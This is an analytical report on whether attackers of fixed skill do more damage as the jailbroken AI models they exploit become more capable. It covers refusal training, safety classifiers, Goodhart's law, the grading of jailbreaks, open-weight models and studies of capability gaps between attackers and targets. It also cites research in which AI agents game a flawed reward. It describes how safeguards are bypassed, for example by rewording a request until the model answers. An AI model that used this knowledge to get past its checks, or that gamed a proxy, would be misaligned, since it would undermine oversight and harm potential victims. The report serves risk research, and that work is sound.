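# Whether attackers of fixed skill do more damage as the AI models they exploit grow more capable

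## How safeguards work and why people can get past them

AI misuse means using an AI model to do harm, for example to break into computer networks or get help with a biological weapon. Companies that build advanced models add safeguards, meaning anything intended to stop a model from helping with harm, but some people find ways past them. A fixed-skill attacker is someone who gets past safeguards and whose expertise, time and budget stay the same while AI models improve. Whether such an attacker does more damage as models grow more capable depends on what safeguards can do.

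Suppose someone has ten free hours, no training in biology or computer security, and only the knowledge that anyone can find online. They want a model's help with something harmful, and they try an old model first and a new one a year or two later.

### What safeguards do

The models in this report are large language models, programs that produce text in reply to text. A chat model answers messages, while an agent is the same kind of model with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that let it carry out a task in many steps.

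The most basic safeguard is refusal training. Developers show the model examples of requests it should decline, and adjust it until it declines those and others like them. The model's refusals are a learned response to features the harmful examples had in common, not a rule that anyone wrote down.

Many companies add classifiers, separate and usually smaller AI systems that check a conversation and can block it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes how the American AI company Anthropic builds them. Its researchers write rules about which content is allowed and which is harmful, generate many artificial conversations from the rules, and train one classifier on what users write and another on what the model answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer design that judges the answer together with the question,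 because an answer can look harmless on its own. To save computation, a simple first check covers every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones to a slower and more accurate check. In the latest version, the first check is a linear probe. It takes numbers from inside the model as the model writes, multiplies each by a learned weight, adds them up, and turns the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful. If the probability passes a cut-off, the exchange goes to the second check.

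A blocked request can still get an answer from a weaker model. For example, when the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, detect a request about cybersecurity or biology, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

Other safeguards operate outside the conversation. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, includes detecting and banning malicious users among them. Anthropic keeps all traffic with its strongest models for 30 days, partly so its staff can find attacks spread over many requests. It also restricts access. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, and at launch only a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers could use it.

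None of these layers measures harm, which happens later, outside the conversation, and depends on who is asking and what they will do with the answer. In cybersecurity, for example, most skills are dual use, meaning they serve both attackers and defenders. A company scanning its own software for flaws may type the same request as an attacker scanning it from outside. A classifier seldom has information about who is doing the work or what authorisation they have, but Anthropic concedes that only this context separates legitimate from harmful cases in the riskier kinds of security work.

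So each safeguard enforces a measurable proxy for harmlessness. Refusal training relies on a request's resemblance to past examples, a classifier on a score, and monitoring on resemblance to known patterns of misuse. Access controls treat an organisation's good standing as a sign of good intentions.

Companies decide which requests to block partly on commercial grounds. In one of their tests, Cunningham and colleagues set the cut-off so that the classifiers would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in a public collection of chats, which ties the cut-off to how many false alarms users will tolerate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block because they are not clearly safe. The company made this band wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The hazards of biology then stayed the same, but in August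 the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% because they were stopping too many harmless questions, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People now apply Goodhart's law to all kinds of proxies. A measure that tracked a goal well enough stops tracking it once people act on the measure.

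Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, give the idea a simple form. A regulator has a goal *G* but cannot observe it, so the regulator picks a metric *M* and a threshold *c*, and permits everything for which *M* ≥ *c*. A company with a classifier is in this position. *G* is how harmless a request is, *M* is how harmless it looks, and *c* is the cut-off. The link between *M* and *G* can break in four ways:

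- **Regressional:** the metric is the goal plus some noise, so whoever selects for a high metric also selects for noise, as a basketball team would if it drafted players on height alone (the example comes from *Embedded Agency* (2019)).
- **Extremal:** selection pushes the metric into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds.
- **Causal:** the regulator's own intervention breaks the link, as when a teacher raises test scores by altering them and nobody learns anything.
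- **Adversarial:** somebody with different goals breaks the link.

Jailbreaks belong to the adversarial kind. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards; "bypass" means the same.

Manheim and Garrabrant's model of the adversarial case applies here with little change. Let *M* = *G* + *X*, where *X* is whatever makes a request look more harmless than it is. The attacker has their own goal, *A*, and knows how the regulator selects, so they favour requests with a high *A* × *X*, which serve that goal and look misleadingly innocent. If *X* averages zero across all possible requests, this product has no correlation with *A*, and selecting for it would gain the attacker nothing. But the regulator removes every request below the threshold. The requests that remain tend to have a positive *X*, so among them a high product does go with a high *A*, and selecting for it helps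 the attacker.

The person with ten hours does this by trial and error. They ask the old model plainly, it refuses, and they reword the request until it answers. The request is as harmful as it was at the start, so *G* has not changed, and all their effort has gone into *X*.

Safeguards can also fail without a jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute has seen models answer some malicious requests directly. Such gaps matter less when people find them by chance than when an attacker searches for them and can reuse any they find. A safeguard's error rate on ordinary traffic, or on a fixed list of old attacks, is therefore weak evidence of how well it will withstand someone looking for gaps. Anthropic reports that its first classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but that outsiders it then paid to try to break the system still found one jailbreak that worked across many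 queries.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to an early version of the scheme, calls the adversarial category too broad and points out that it is defined by agents, while the other categories are defined by statistics. This criticism has some merit. Manheim and Garrabrant themselves write that adversaries work through the other mechanisms, and jailbreaks fit that description. One jailbreak may exploit noise near the cut-off, and another may use a prompt unlike anything in the safeguards' training. The category is still worth keeping because the attacker contributes the search for these weaknesses, and the amount of searching stays constant for an attacker of fixed skill. Manheim and Garrabrant tie the importance of Goodhart effects to how much power goes into optimising the proxy, and by that measure ten hours of amateur effort puts the same pressure on a new model's safeguards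 as on an old one's.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks into three grades by what they unblock. A minor jailbreak gets through a request that the classifiers would otherwise have blocked, but the request falls inside the safety margin or in the ambiguous area just beyond it. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of them.

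These grades were central to a dispute in June 2026. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit it. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic withdrew the model from all users for almost three weeks. Anthropic classed the jailbreak as minor, arguing that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The company was judging a flaw in its own product, but outsiders with access to those weaker models could repeat the comparison.

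Universal jailbreaks worry researchers most because serious harm usually takes many steps, and a person who has to defeat the safeguards again at each step will run out of time. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published in December 2025, describes a universal jailbreak as a recipe that consistently yields accurate harmful information over many interactions, unlike a single toxic reply. Definitions vary in strictness, so different teams' counts of universal jailbreaks are not directly comparable. Cunningham and colleagues count a jailbreak as universal if it works on a majority of the target questions in a field, while the research nonprofit FAR.AI, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), requires it to work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests.

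No developer claims to have ruled out jailbreaks. By the time of its trends report, the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. In spring 2026 it built one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to The Decoder. Anthropic writes in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that perfect resistance is probably out of reach for now. The company says it aims instead to make jailbreaks either narrow or very difficult to produce, and to catch the successful ones through monitoring.

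### Open-weight models

That strategy depends on the company running the model. When people use a model through a company's website or programming interface, every request passes through the company's computers, so the company can check it, close the account behind it and fix a weakness after someone reports it. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier within about two weeks. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also raises more false alarms in routine programming.

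An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers that training produced, anyone can download and run. The developer can't run a classifier on these users' requests or close their accounts. The UK AI Security Institute explains that basic techniques remove the refusal training cheaply, users can switch off any additional monitoring, and the developer can't patch copies it no longer hosts. Davies estimates that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Developers could still protect a downloaded model by leaving certain harmful material out of its training data, so that the model never learns it. The institute sees early evidence that this works, but it remains unclear how precisely the method can remove a dangerous ability without harming useful ones.

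An open-weight model therefore hardly poses a Goodhart problem for the person with ten hours, because they can remove the part of the system that checks requests for harm instead of having to make a request look harmless.

### The attacker's capability and the model's

When people talk about AI misuse, they can easily confuse the attacker's capability with that of the exploited model, meaning the model whose safeguards the attacker gets past and whose abilities they then use.

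An attacker's capability has two parts. The scale that Anthropic proposed in July 2026 for grading jailbreaks counts skill with language models, which helps a person reproduce a jailbreak, separately from expertise in the harmful field, which helps them tell a good answer from a bad one, so a skilled jailbreaker may know no biology. The person in the example has little of either and acquires no more.

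The exploited model's capability is what it can do without its safeguards, regardless of how strong those safeguards are. For example, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different levels of protection, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the same arrangement for their successors. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a developer puts into them.

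Both things can change between the person's first attempt and their second. The institute compared two leading systems released six months apart. For the earlier one, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a flaw that was already public, which is the kind available to the person in the example. Breaking the later one took an expert more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer, so ten hours would probably not be enough. But much depends on which new model the person picks. In July 2026 FAR.AI tested four leading models and found no universal jailbreak for two of them, but hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the other two, some made from parts that anyone could find online in about fifteen minutes.

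The models behind the safeguards have also become more capable. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 5% of the institute's software tasks that take a human at least an hour. By mid-2025, the best models completed over 40%. The payments company Stripe reported that, in early testing, Fable 5 took one day to make a change to Stripe's code that would have taken a whole team more than two months.

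## The claim and its five premises

Suppose the person with ten hours gets past the safeguards of both the old model and the new one, which is far more capable, and has learned nothing in between. Whether they can now do more damage depends on whether their own skill or the old model's capability was limiting the damage before.

### The optimistic argument

One argument is that attackers' own skill limits the damage they can do by gaming safeguards. Losses from gaming a proxy grow with the skill of whoever games it, and human attackers hardly improve from one year to the next, so the damage stays bounded however good the models become.

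The link between skill and losses has good support. Manheim and Garrabrant tie Goodhart effects to the power behind the optimisation, and *Embedded Agency* roughly orders the four variants by how much power it takes before they appear, with the adversarial one last. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested the link on AI agents that learn by trial and error to earn a high score, called a reward. They built four simulated environments where the reward was a flawed stand-in for the real goal, and varied the agents' capability, for instance by changing model size and training length. The more capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward while doing worse on the real goal. Sometimes, past a certain level of capability, the agent abruptly switched to a different behaviour and its performance on the real goal dropped sharply.

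*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves mathematically that a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy will cause a catastrophe, unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. But a proxy with little information can be useful if the agent's capabilities are limited enough.

Human attackers seem to be the limited kind of agent. *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the 2017 post in which Garrabrant first described the four variants, suggests that secrecy may be enough to protect a proxy from adversaries who are not superintelligent. For example, an employer might not tell staff which metrics it uses to evaluate them. An AI company can likewise keep the details of its classifiers secret.

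Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) provide the most data on the claim that attackers hardly improve. For *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, they collected about 2.2 million real chatbot conversations, including some from hacking events where people were trying to break the models. They counted a conversation as a jailbreak attempt if the user's messages scored as toxic, and as a success if the model's replies did too. They then compared a sample of these attempts with ordinary conversations on measures of complexity such as length, range of vocabulary and predictability. Of 36 comparisons, 33 showed a negligible difference and three a small one. In the one dataset that covered a long enough period, users' messages became neither more complex nor more toxic, while the models' replies became less toxic in June 2023 and largely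 stayed that way. Creo and colleagues conclude that users are "stuck" at a certain level of complexity while defences advance.

This is weaker support than it looks. Toxicity scores mostly detect abusive language, so a polite request for help with breaking into a network could count as an ordinary conversation. The sample also provides little evidence about professional attackers. Davies, whose team at the UK AI Security Institute attacks models as its job, reports that the team has answered each advance in defence with more sophisticated attacks, and expects dedicated adversaries to do the same. Creo and colleagues themselves call the situation a "fragile equilibrium", because researchers might develop better jailbreaks that laypeople then copy.

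### The attacker supplies the way in

Damage may not stay bounded even if attackers never improve. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, the same agent found the gap in the reward and acted on it, so its capability determined both how well it exploited the gap and how much harm followed. In a jailbreak, the attacker gets past the safeguards and the exploited model then carries out the harmful task. The attacker's skill limits how often the safeguards fail, but the damage from each failure also depends on what the model can do.

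The same is true in Manheim and Garrabrant's model from the previous section. The attacker spends the ten hours on *X*, the misleading appearance of harmlessness. A stronger AI model lowers *G*, the real harmlessness of the request. If the old AI model answered a request for attack code with a broken program and the new one answers it with a working program, the same request has become more dangerous without any further work by the attacker.

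Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives the most forceful version of this reply in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He starts from a warning that the computer scientist Bill Joy published 25 years earlier, that new technologies would put mass destruction within reach of individuals. Destruction on that scale takes both motive and ability, and few people have both. Amodei suspects the two may even be negatively correlated, since a person who could release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose. Exceptions such as the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with sarin gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, are rare. He argues that a powerful model would break the correlation, because renting one "gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people".

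Amodei also raises what he considers the best objection, that people may not use the abilities a model offers them. A biological attack is likely to infect the attacker, and months of careful work may take more patience than most disturbed individuals have. Amodei thinks this is flimsy protection, because ideologically motivated terrorists do spend months on such work and even a very rare motive needs to arise only once. The objection still matters for less extreme harms, because it shows that a model's ability leads to damage only if a person gets in, understands what the model offers and acts on it.

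### Three readings of "fixed"

The word "fixed" can mean that the attacker is the same person with the same expertise, has the same hours and money, or uses the same technique. The answer for the same two models can depend on which meaning is used.

The two tests by the UK AI Security Institute are a hard case of this kind. Breaking the earlier system took ten minutes and a public technique, while breaking the later one took more than seven hours and a new jailbreak. If either the technique or the ten-minute limit stays fixed, the attack on the later system fails. If only the expertise stays fixed, both attacks succeed, because the institute's experts could keep working until they found a jailbreak. The new jailbreak worked about as well as the old one.

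*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the paper behind FAR.AI's comparison of four leading models, estimates how much an attacker would expect to spend trying candidate jailbreaks one after another before finding a universal one. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, finding one cost under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while no universal jailbreak was found for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. For those two, the paper estimates with 95% confidence that finding one, if it exists, would cost at least $14,200. Whether an attacker with $1,000 succeeded would therefore have depended on which model they picked. The estimate assumes that the attacker already has a stock of candidates to try, so it leaves out the skill needed to assemble one.

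The stock of jailbreaks available to an attacker can grow even if the attacker learns nothing. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) responds to the concern that non-experts can now use many widely known jailbreaks, and studies how to automate the choice among them. A technique that never changes can also become more valuable. In *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* (2026), the blogger dlscience imagines a jailbreak that lets an attacker make $100 from software vulnerabilities today. Once the model's capabilities have doubled, the same jailbreak brings in $200 if it still works.

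A fixed-skill attacker here has constant expertise, time and budget but may change technique. This definition comes closest to a real person's position. Someone whose old trick has stopped working can look online for a new one, but can't as easily find seven spare hours or acquire a specialist's training. The other definitions would also bias the answer. If the technique were fixed, a company could stop the attacker by repairing a single flaw. Safeguards would hardly seem to matter if expertise were fixed but time were unlimited, because experts have so far always got through in the institute's tests.

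### A working formula

A simple formula helps to keep the parts of the argument apart. It is a device made for this question, and no source uses it in exactly this form:

damage = attempts × chance of bypass × (what the person can do with the jailbroken model − what the person could do anyway) × share not stopped by defenders

Damage here means the damage that jailbreaks add. The difference in brackets is the attacker's gain, measured in a unit that suits the harm, such as thousands of dollars stolen per attempt.

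The closest published relative comes from Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, who show how a developer could argue that its safeguards keep risk low. They calculate the risk in a given situation as

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the expected number of attempts and *D* the expected damage from a successful one. The function *f*(*t*) describes how attackers differ in the time *t* they will invest, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after that much time, so the integral is the average chance of success. The developer works this out once for a world with the model and once for a world without it, and the difference is the risk the model adds.

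In this model, safeguards work by using up the attacker's time. Suppose a novice would have a certain chance of success after ten hours with an unprotected model, and getting around the safeguards for the same requests takes another thirty hours. The novice then needs forty hours to reach the same chance, and many will have given up by then. The working formula replaces this curve with a single probability of bypassing the safeguards. This is cruder, but it suits an attacker with a fixed number of hours, who either gets past the safeguards in time or does not.

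*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) similarly splits the risk into the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the probability of success and the damage per attack. It tentatively estimates that AI raises the risk for seven of nine kinds of cyberattack, with all four factors contributing and none dominating. If that is right, looking only at how bad a single attack could become will miss part of the increase.

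The subtraction in the brackets has a precedent in Anthropic's draft scale for grading jailbreaks, which rates them by the capabilities that attackers "would not otherwise have had". If a jailbreak takes an attacker no further than existing tools do, it rates zero and the scoring stops there. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious software vulnerability from December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find it then, when supposedly no other tool could, would have received a higher rating. Today the same jailbreak would rate zero, even though the model does the same thing, because every scanner detects the vulnerability.

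### The five premises

The claim that fixed-skill attackers do more damage as models improve needs the model's growing ability to survive every step between the safeguards and the victim. It rests on five premises:

1. The bypass stays within reach. A person with the same skill, hours and money must still be able to get past the newer model's safeguards. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) gives one reason for doubt: when AI models played the attacker, their success fell rapidly once the target was more capable than they were.
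2. The jailbroken model keeps its ability. Getting past the safeguards may also make the model's answers worse, and *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) finds that the loss grows with the amount of text a jailbreak adds.
3. The person can use that ability. An attacker who doesn't know what to ask for, or can't carry out the instructions, gets less out of the model than it could provide.
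4. The result exceeds the counterfactual baseline, which is what the attacker could do without the jailbreak, using the best other tools of the day.
5. Defenders do not absorb the difference. They may use better models too, for example to find and repair flaws in critical infrastructure before anyone attacks it.

The formula's chance of bypass is the probability that the attacker jailbreaks the model. What the attacker can do with the jailbroken model depends on how much ability it keeps and how much of that ability they can use. The formula subtracts the baseline, and its last factor accounts for the defenders.

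None of the premises concerns the number of attempts, which is constant if the same people try equally often. In practice it may rise, because an agent that carries out most of an attack could let one person launch more attacks in the same ten hours. New people may also join in, since, as dlscience points out, some competent attackers may be ignoring jailbreaks only because today's models are too weak for their purposes.

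### When damage rises and when it falls

The premises can hold to different degrees, so the outcome depends on how much each factor changes. The numbers below are invented.

| Situation | Attempts | Chance of bypass | Gain | Share not stopped | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 100 | 0.5 | 15 − 5 = 10 | 0.5 | 250 |
| Stronger model, all else equal | 100 | 0.5 | 45 − 5 = 40 | 0.5 | 1,000 |
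| Stronger model with better safeguards | 100 | 0.05 | 45 − 5 = 40 | 0.5 | 100 |
| Stronger model, but free tools also improved | 100 | 0.5 | 45 − 33 = 12 | 0.5 | 300 |

If only the model changes, and a jailbreak gives each attacker four times as much as before, the same people with the same skills do four times the damage. With much better safeguards, the damage falls below its original level, although each successful attacker still gains four times as much. If free tools have nearly caught up with the model, the damage from jailbreaks rises only slightly.

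Damage falls only if the other factors together shrink faster than the gain grows. If the gain quadruples, their product has to drop below a quarter of its previous value. Reducing the chance of bypass from 0.5 to 0.125 would exactly cancel the stronger model's effect. So would reducing it to 0.25, if defenders also halved the share of attacks they fail to stop. A larger number of attackers can also cancel the benefit of better safeguards. With 300 attempts instead of 100, the damage in the table's third row would be 300, which is more than the damage with the old model.

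For the institute's two systems, the rule gives opposite results depending on what stays fixed. The chance of bypass barely changes for an expert with a free day, so any growth in the gain means more damage. For someone with ten minutes and only the old public technique, the chance drops to about zero, so a more capable new model doesn't lead to more damage.

The formula counts only the damage that jailbreaks add, so it leaves out what attackers could do with free tools anyway. With the old model, each attacker could do 5 units of damage without a jailbreak, which comes to 250 in total after defenders stop half. Once free tools improve, each can do 33, or 1,650 in total. When the damage from jailbreaks is included, the total rises from 500 to 1,950. A company could then truthfully report that jailbreaks of its model make little difference, even though the same people do almost four times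 as much harm as before.

Averages can also mislead when the attackers most likely to get through are those who can do the most with the model. Suppose half of the 100 attackers are skilled, with a 0.9 chance of getting through and a gain of 18, and the other half have a 0.1 chance and a gain of 2. The average chance is still 0.5 and the average gain is still 10, so the formula gives 250. Calculated separately, the two groups do damage of 405 and 5, for a total of 410. Applying the formula to one kind of attacker at a time is therefore safer. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) follows a similar principle for cyberattacks. It sorts attackers into five tiers, from low-skilled people who attack in large numbers up to state-level operators, and its equation for expected harm keeps the different routes to harm separate.

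The formula also leaves out time. Clymer and colleagues simulated what happens after someone discovers a universal jailbreak for a well-protected model. Serious attempts take a while, so with their example numbers the risk took three months to pass the developer's limit. A developer who repairs the safeguards or restricts access within a month, as they propose, would stay below it. But they warn that this reasoning fails for attacks that need only a few requests or a few days, since attackers may do the damage before the developer can respond.

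## Whether a stronger model is harder for the same person to get past

The first premise is that a person with the same skill, time and money can still get past the safeguards of a newer, more capable model. The evidence on this conflicts. When researchers had AI models attack other AI models, most attacks failed once the target was much more capable than the attacker. The target's capability made little difference when the attackers were people.

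### AI attackers and the capability gap

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, by Alexander Panfilov and colleagues, tested 22 open-weight models as attackers against 29 target models, in more than 600 pairs. The researchers removed the attackers' safeguards so that none would refuse to take part. The targets ranged from a Llama model with one billion parameters to closed systems such as OpenAI's o3. The attackers used four published methods that imitate how people try to persuade a model to comply, and made up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests from a standard test set. The attack success rate is the share of requests for which at least one attempt produced a harmful answer. For each pair, the researchers used the rate from the most successful method.

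Capability here means a score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from engineering to law and psychology. Random guessing earns about 0.11, and the strongest attacker scored 0.62. An attacker's success rate, averaged over all targets, rose almost in a straight line with its exam score. Stronger targets were also harder to attack successfully. The highest success rate any attacker reached against a target fell slowly as the target's score approached 0.62, and quickly above it.

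Panfilov and colleagues explain both patterns by the capability gap, which is the attacker's capability minus the target's. Against any one target, the success rate follows an S-shaped curve as this gap grows. Attackers rarely succeed when they are far less capable than the target and usually succeed when they are far more capable, and in between a small change in the gap changes the success rate a lot.

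To fit the curve, they first stretch both the exam scores and the success rates with the logit function, logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which spreads out values close to 0 and 1. On this scale, a rise from 0.89 to 0.99 on the exam counts almost five times as much as a rise from 0.20 to 0.30. The gap *δ* is the attacker's stretched score minus the target's, and the S-curve becomes a straight line:

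logit(success rate) = *k* × *δ* + *b*

The slope *k* sets how fast the success rate falls as the target becomes more capable relative to the attacker, and *b* sets the success rate when the two are equally capable. The median line across the targets, excluding four with poor fits, has *k* = 1.73 and *b* = −0.79. When attacker and target are equally capable, the gap is zero, so the success rate has a logit of −0.79, or about 31%.

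For their forecast, the researchers put a person in the attacker's place, with an assumed exam score of 0.898, and let the target's score rise. The formula then gives these success rates:

| Target's exam score | Capability gap *δ* | Predicted success of the human attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 1.69 | 89% |
| 0.80 | 0.79 | 64% |
| 0.898 | 0 | 31% |
| 0.95 | −0.77 | 11% |
| 0.99 | −2.42 | 0.7% |

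If the forecast is right, the first premise fails as models improve, because a person of fixed skill would find each generation harder to jailbreak even if developers did no more for safety than they do now.

The forecast depends on a general exam score being a fair measure of skill at attacking. A human expert might score 0.898, and the person with ten hours would score far lower. If that person scored, hypothetically, 0.40, the formula would give them a 2% success rate against a model scoring 0.80, compared with 64% for the expert. But the attack that broke the earlier of the UK AI Security Institute's two systems in ten minutes was already public, and copying a public attack takes no knowledge of law or engineering.

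The result also depends on how well the AI attackers imitate people. Panfilov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kritz and colleagues in which the most capable AI attackers did as well as experienced human ones. But they concede that people apply what they learn from one harmful request to the next, whereas their AI attackers began every request afresh. Of the four attack methods they tried, the more effective ones kept working across a wider capability gap between attacker and target, so a new method could postpone the decline in success. The tests also allowed only 25 attempts, fewer than a determined person could make in a weekend.

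### Human attackers and their hours

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, and has so far found one in every system it has tested. The time rose roughly fortyfold between two systems released six months apart, from ten minutes to more than seven hours. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. The institute doesn't name the systems, so outsiders can't check how much more capable the later one was.

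It attributes the increase to investment. Several companies added layers of defence in the months around these tests, including classifiers, new kinds of safety training and faster repair of reported jailbreaks. Davies's team has not yet seen evidence that the improvement comes mainly from smarter models understanding the situation well enough to stop giving harmful answers. He says people expected this when he entered the field.

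To check the effect of capability separately, the institute used data from a public competition that it ran with the security company Gray Swan AI. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the competition, in which people competed for money to make AI agents break their rules, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. For each model, the institute compared the success rate of a selection of these attacks with the model's score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. The R² was 0.097, meaning that a straight-line relationship with capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness. More capable models were slightly more robust, as Davies acknowledges, but the effect was small compared with a fortyfold change.

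His best evidence comes from tests on a single model. His team took about five hours to get past its safeguards against biological misuse, and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. The model's intelligence was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the thirtyfold difference, whereas the company had put its effort into preventing biological misuse.

Davies acknowledges that hours of expert time are a crude measure. They depend on who is attacking and which ideas that person tries first, and a comparison of two systems is too small to average out luck.

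### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from what each study held constant. Panfilov and colleagues fitted each curve to a single target and varied only the attacker, so their curves are good evidence that stronger attackers do better against the same model. The forecast depends on a different claim, that the same attacker does worse against stronger models. To test that, they have to compare targets from different companies and years, and those targets differ in safety training as well as in capability.

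Developers rarely disclose how much effort went into each target's safety, so the researchers used the exam score as a stand-in, though they would have preferred to measure that effort directly. If companies give their more capable models more safety training, the exam score will predict robustness even if capability itself has no effect on it.

Four early Llama models, which the forecast leaves out, help to separate the effect of capability from that of safety effort. They scored low on the exam but resisted far more capable attackers. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that intensive safety training is the reason, and note that the three Llama 2 models among them were also known for refusing harmless questions. Later Llama models scored higher and followed the general trend, so a more capable model from the same company was sometimes easier to attack than its predecessor. This is hard to reconcile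 with a law that robustness rises with capability, but it is what one would expect if safety effort matters most.

The range of models tested also matters. Some targets in the AI-against-AI experiments were so weak that they could barely hold a conversation. The competition used agents that could operate tools, so it probably included no models that weak. A relationship that is obvious between a tiny model and a leading one can disappear among leading models alone, just as height predicts success at basketball across a whole school but hardly at all within a professional team. Someone choosing between last year's best model and this year's is comparing leading models, so the relationship may not hold for them.

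The choice of exam could also weaken the link. Attackers' success tracked their scores in subjects such as psychology and philosophy more closely than their scores in science and engineering, and Panfilov and colleagues speculate that persuasiveness explains this. If a target's resistance likewise depends on how well it infers people's intentions, a science test like GPQA would measure only part of what makes it resistant. But models that do well on one exam tend to do well on others, so the choice of exam probably weakens the link only a little.

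A larger difference is in the attackers. The institute used a curated set of attacks from a large crowd competing for prizes. An AI attacker with a fixed method and 25 attempts resembles an ordinary person trying on their own, while the competition data resemble what that person could copy from the crowd. Someone who spends ten hours inventing an approach may well do worse against a smarter model, while someone who finds a working approach online in that time may hardly notice the difference.

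Overall, the institute's explanation has better support than the forecast. The gap between attacker and target matters, but nobody has yet shown that making a model more capable, with safety effort held constant, keeps a human attacker out.

### Size, training and the cost of attack

Experiments on small models can hold more things constant. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) asked whether robustness grows with size as other abilities do, and what happens when attackers and defenders both use more computing power. Gleave (2024), a co-author, describes the main results in a talk, *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* The team trained models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters to sort texts into two classes, such as harmful and harmless answers, or spam and ordinary email. They then used computer-generated attacks to try to make the models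 misclassify texts that they had classified correctly.

Gleave calls the effect of size alone a mess, with larger models clearly more robust on some tasks and hardly more robust on others. In the spam task, it took a nearly thousandfold increase in size to cut the attack success rate from around 90% to 10%. Attack success rose much more predictably with the amount of computation an attacker used, although each further gain took more computation against larger models.

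The team then tried adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model, add the attacks to its training data and repeat the process. The defender had to double the computation used for adversarial training to double the computation an attacker needed for the same success rate. But the defender used orders of magnitude more computation than the attacker, so Gleave judged that the attacker still had the advantage.

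That result is less discouraging when the attacker never improves, because the attacker's resources stay the same while a company can put more into every new model. If the proportional relationship held for real safeguards, tenfold more adversarial training would mean a jailbreak took about ten times the resources, and many people with fixed resources would drop out. That protection would come from the extra training, not from the model being more capable. The result also comes from small models doing a simple task, so the exact proportions may not hold for a commercial chatbot.

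When the team changed the attack slightly after adversarial training, the small models lost much of their protection, more than the larger ones did. Greater capability may therefore make safety training more effective, even where capability alone provides little safety.

Newer studies of small open-weight models also find that size is an unreliable guide to resistance. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measured how much computation an attack needs and found that larger Qwen2.5 models gain more protection against some kinds of attack than against others. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found that larger models tended to resist better, but it tested only seven models, so the trend could be chance (*p* = 0.12). Attacks succeeded 62% of the time against a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, but only 17% and 18% of the time against two Llama models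 with 8 billion. Adding a simple safety reminder to the Mistral model's instructions cut the success rate from 50% to 10% on a set of 20 attacks, a difference almost as large as the one between Mistral and Llama.

Research on the board game Go showed early on that a highly capable system can still be vulnerable to attack. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, from 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, even though human amateurs could beat it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned its strategy and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo in February 2023 without a computer's help during play. KataGo's developers and academic researchers then trained Go programs against the known strategy. A 2024 follow-up, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially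 Robust?*, found that some of these defences stopped the original attack but none withstood a newly trained attacker.

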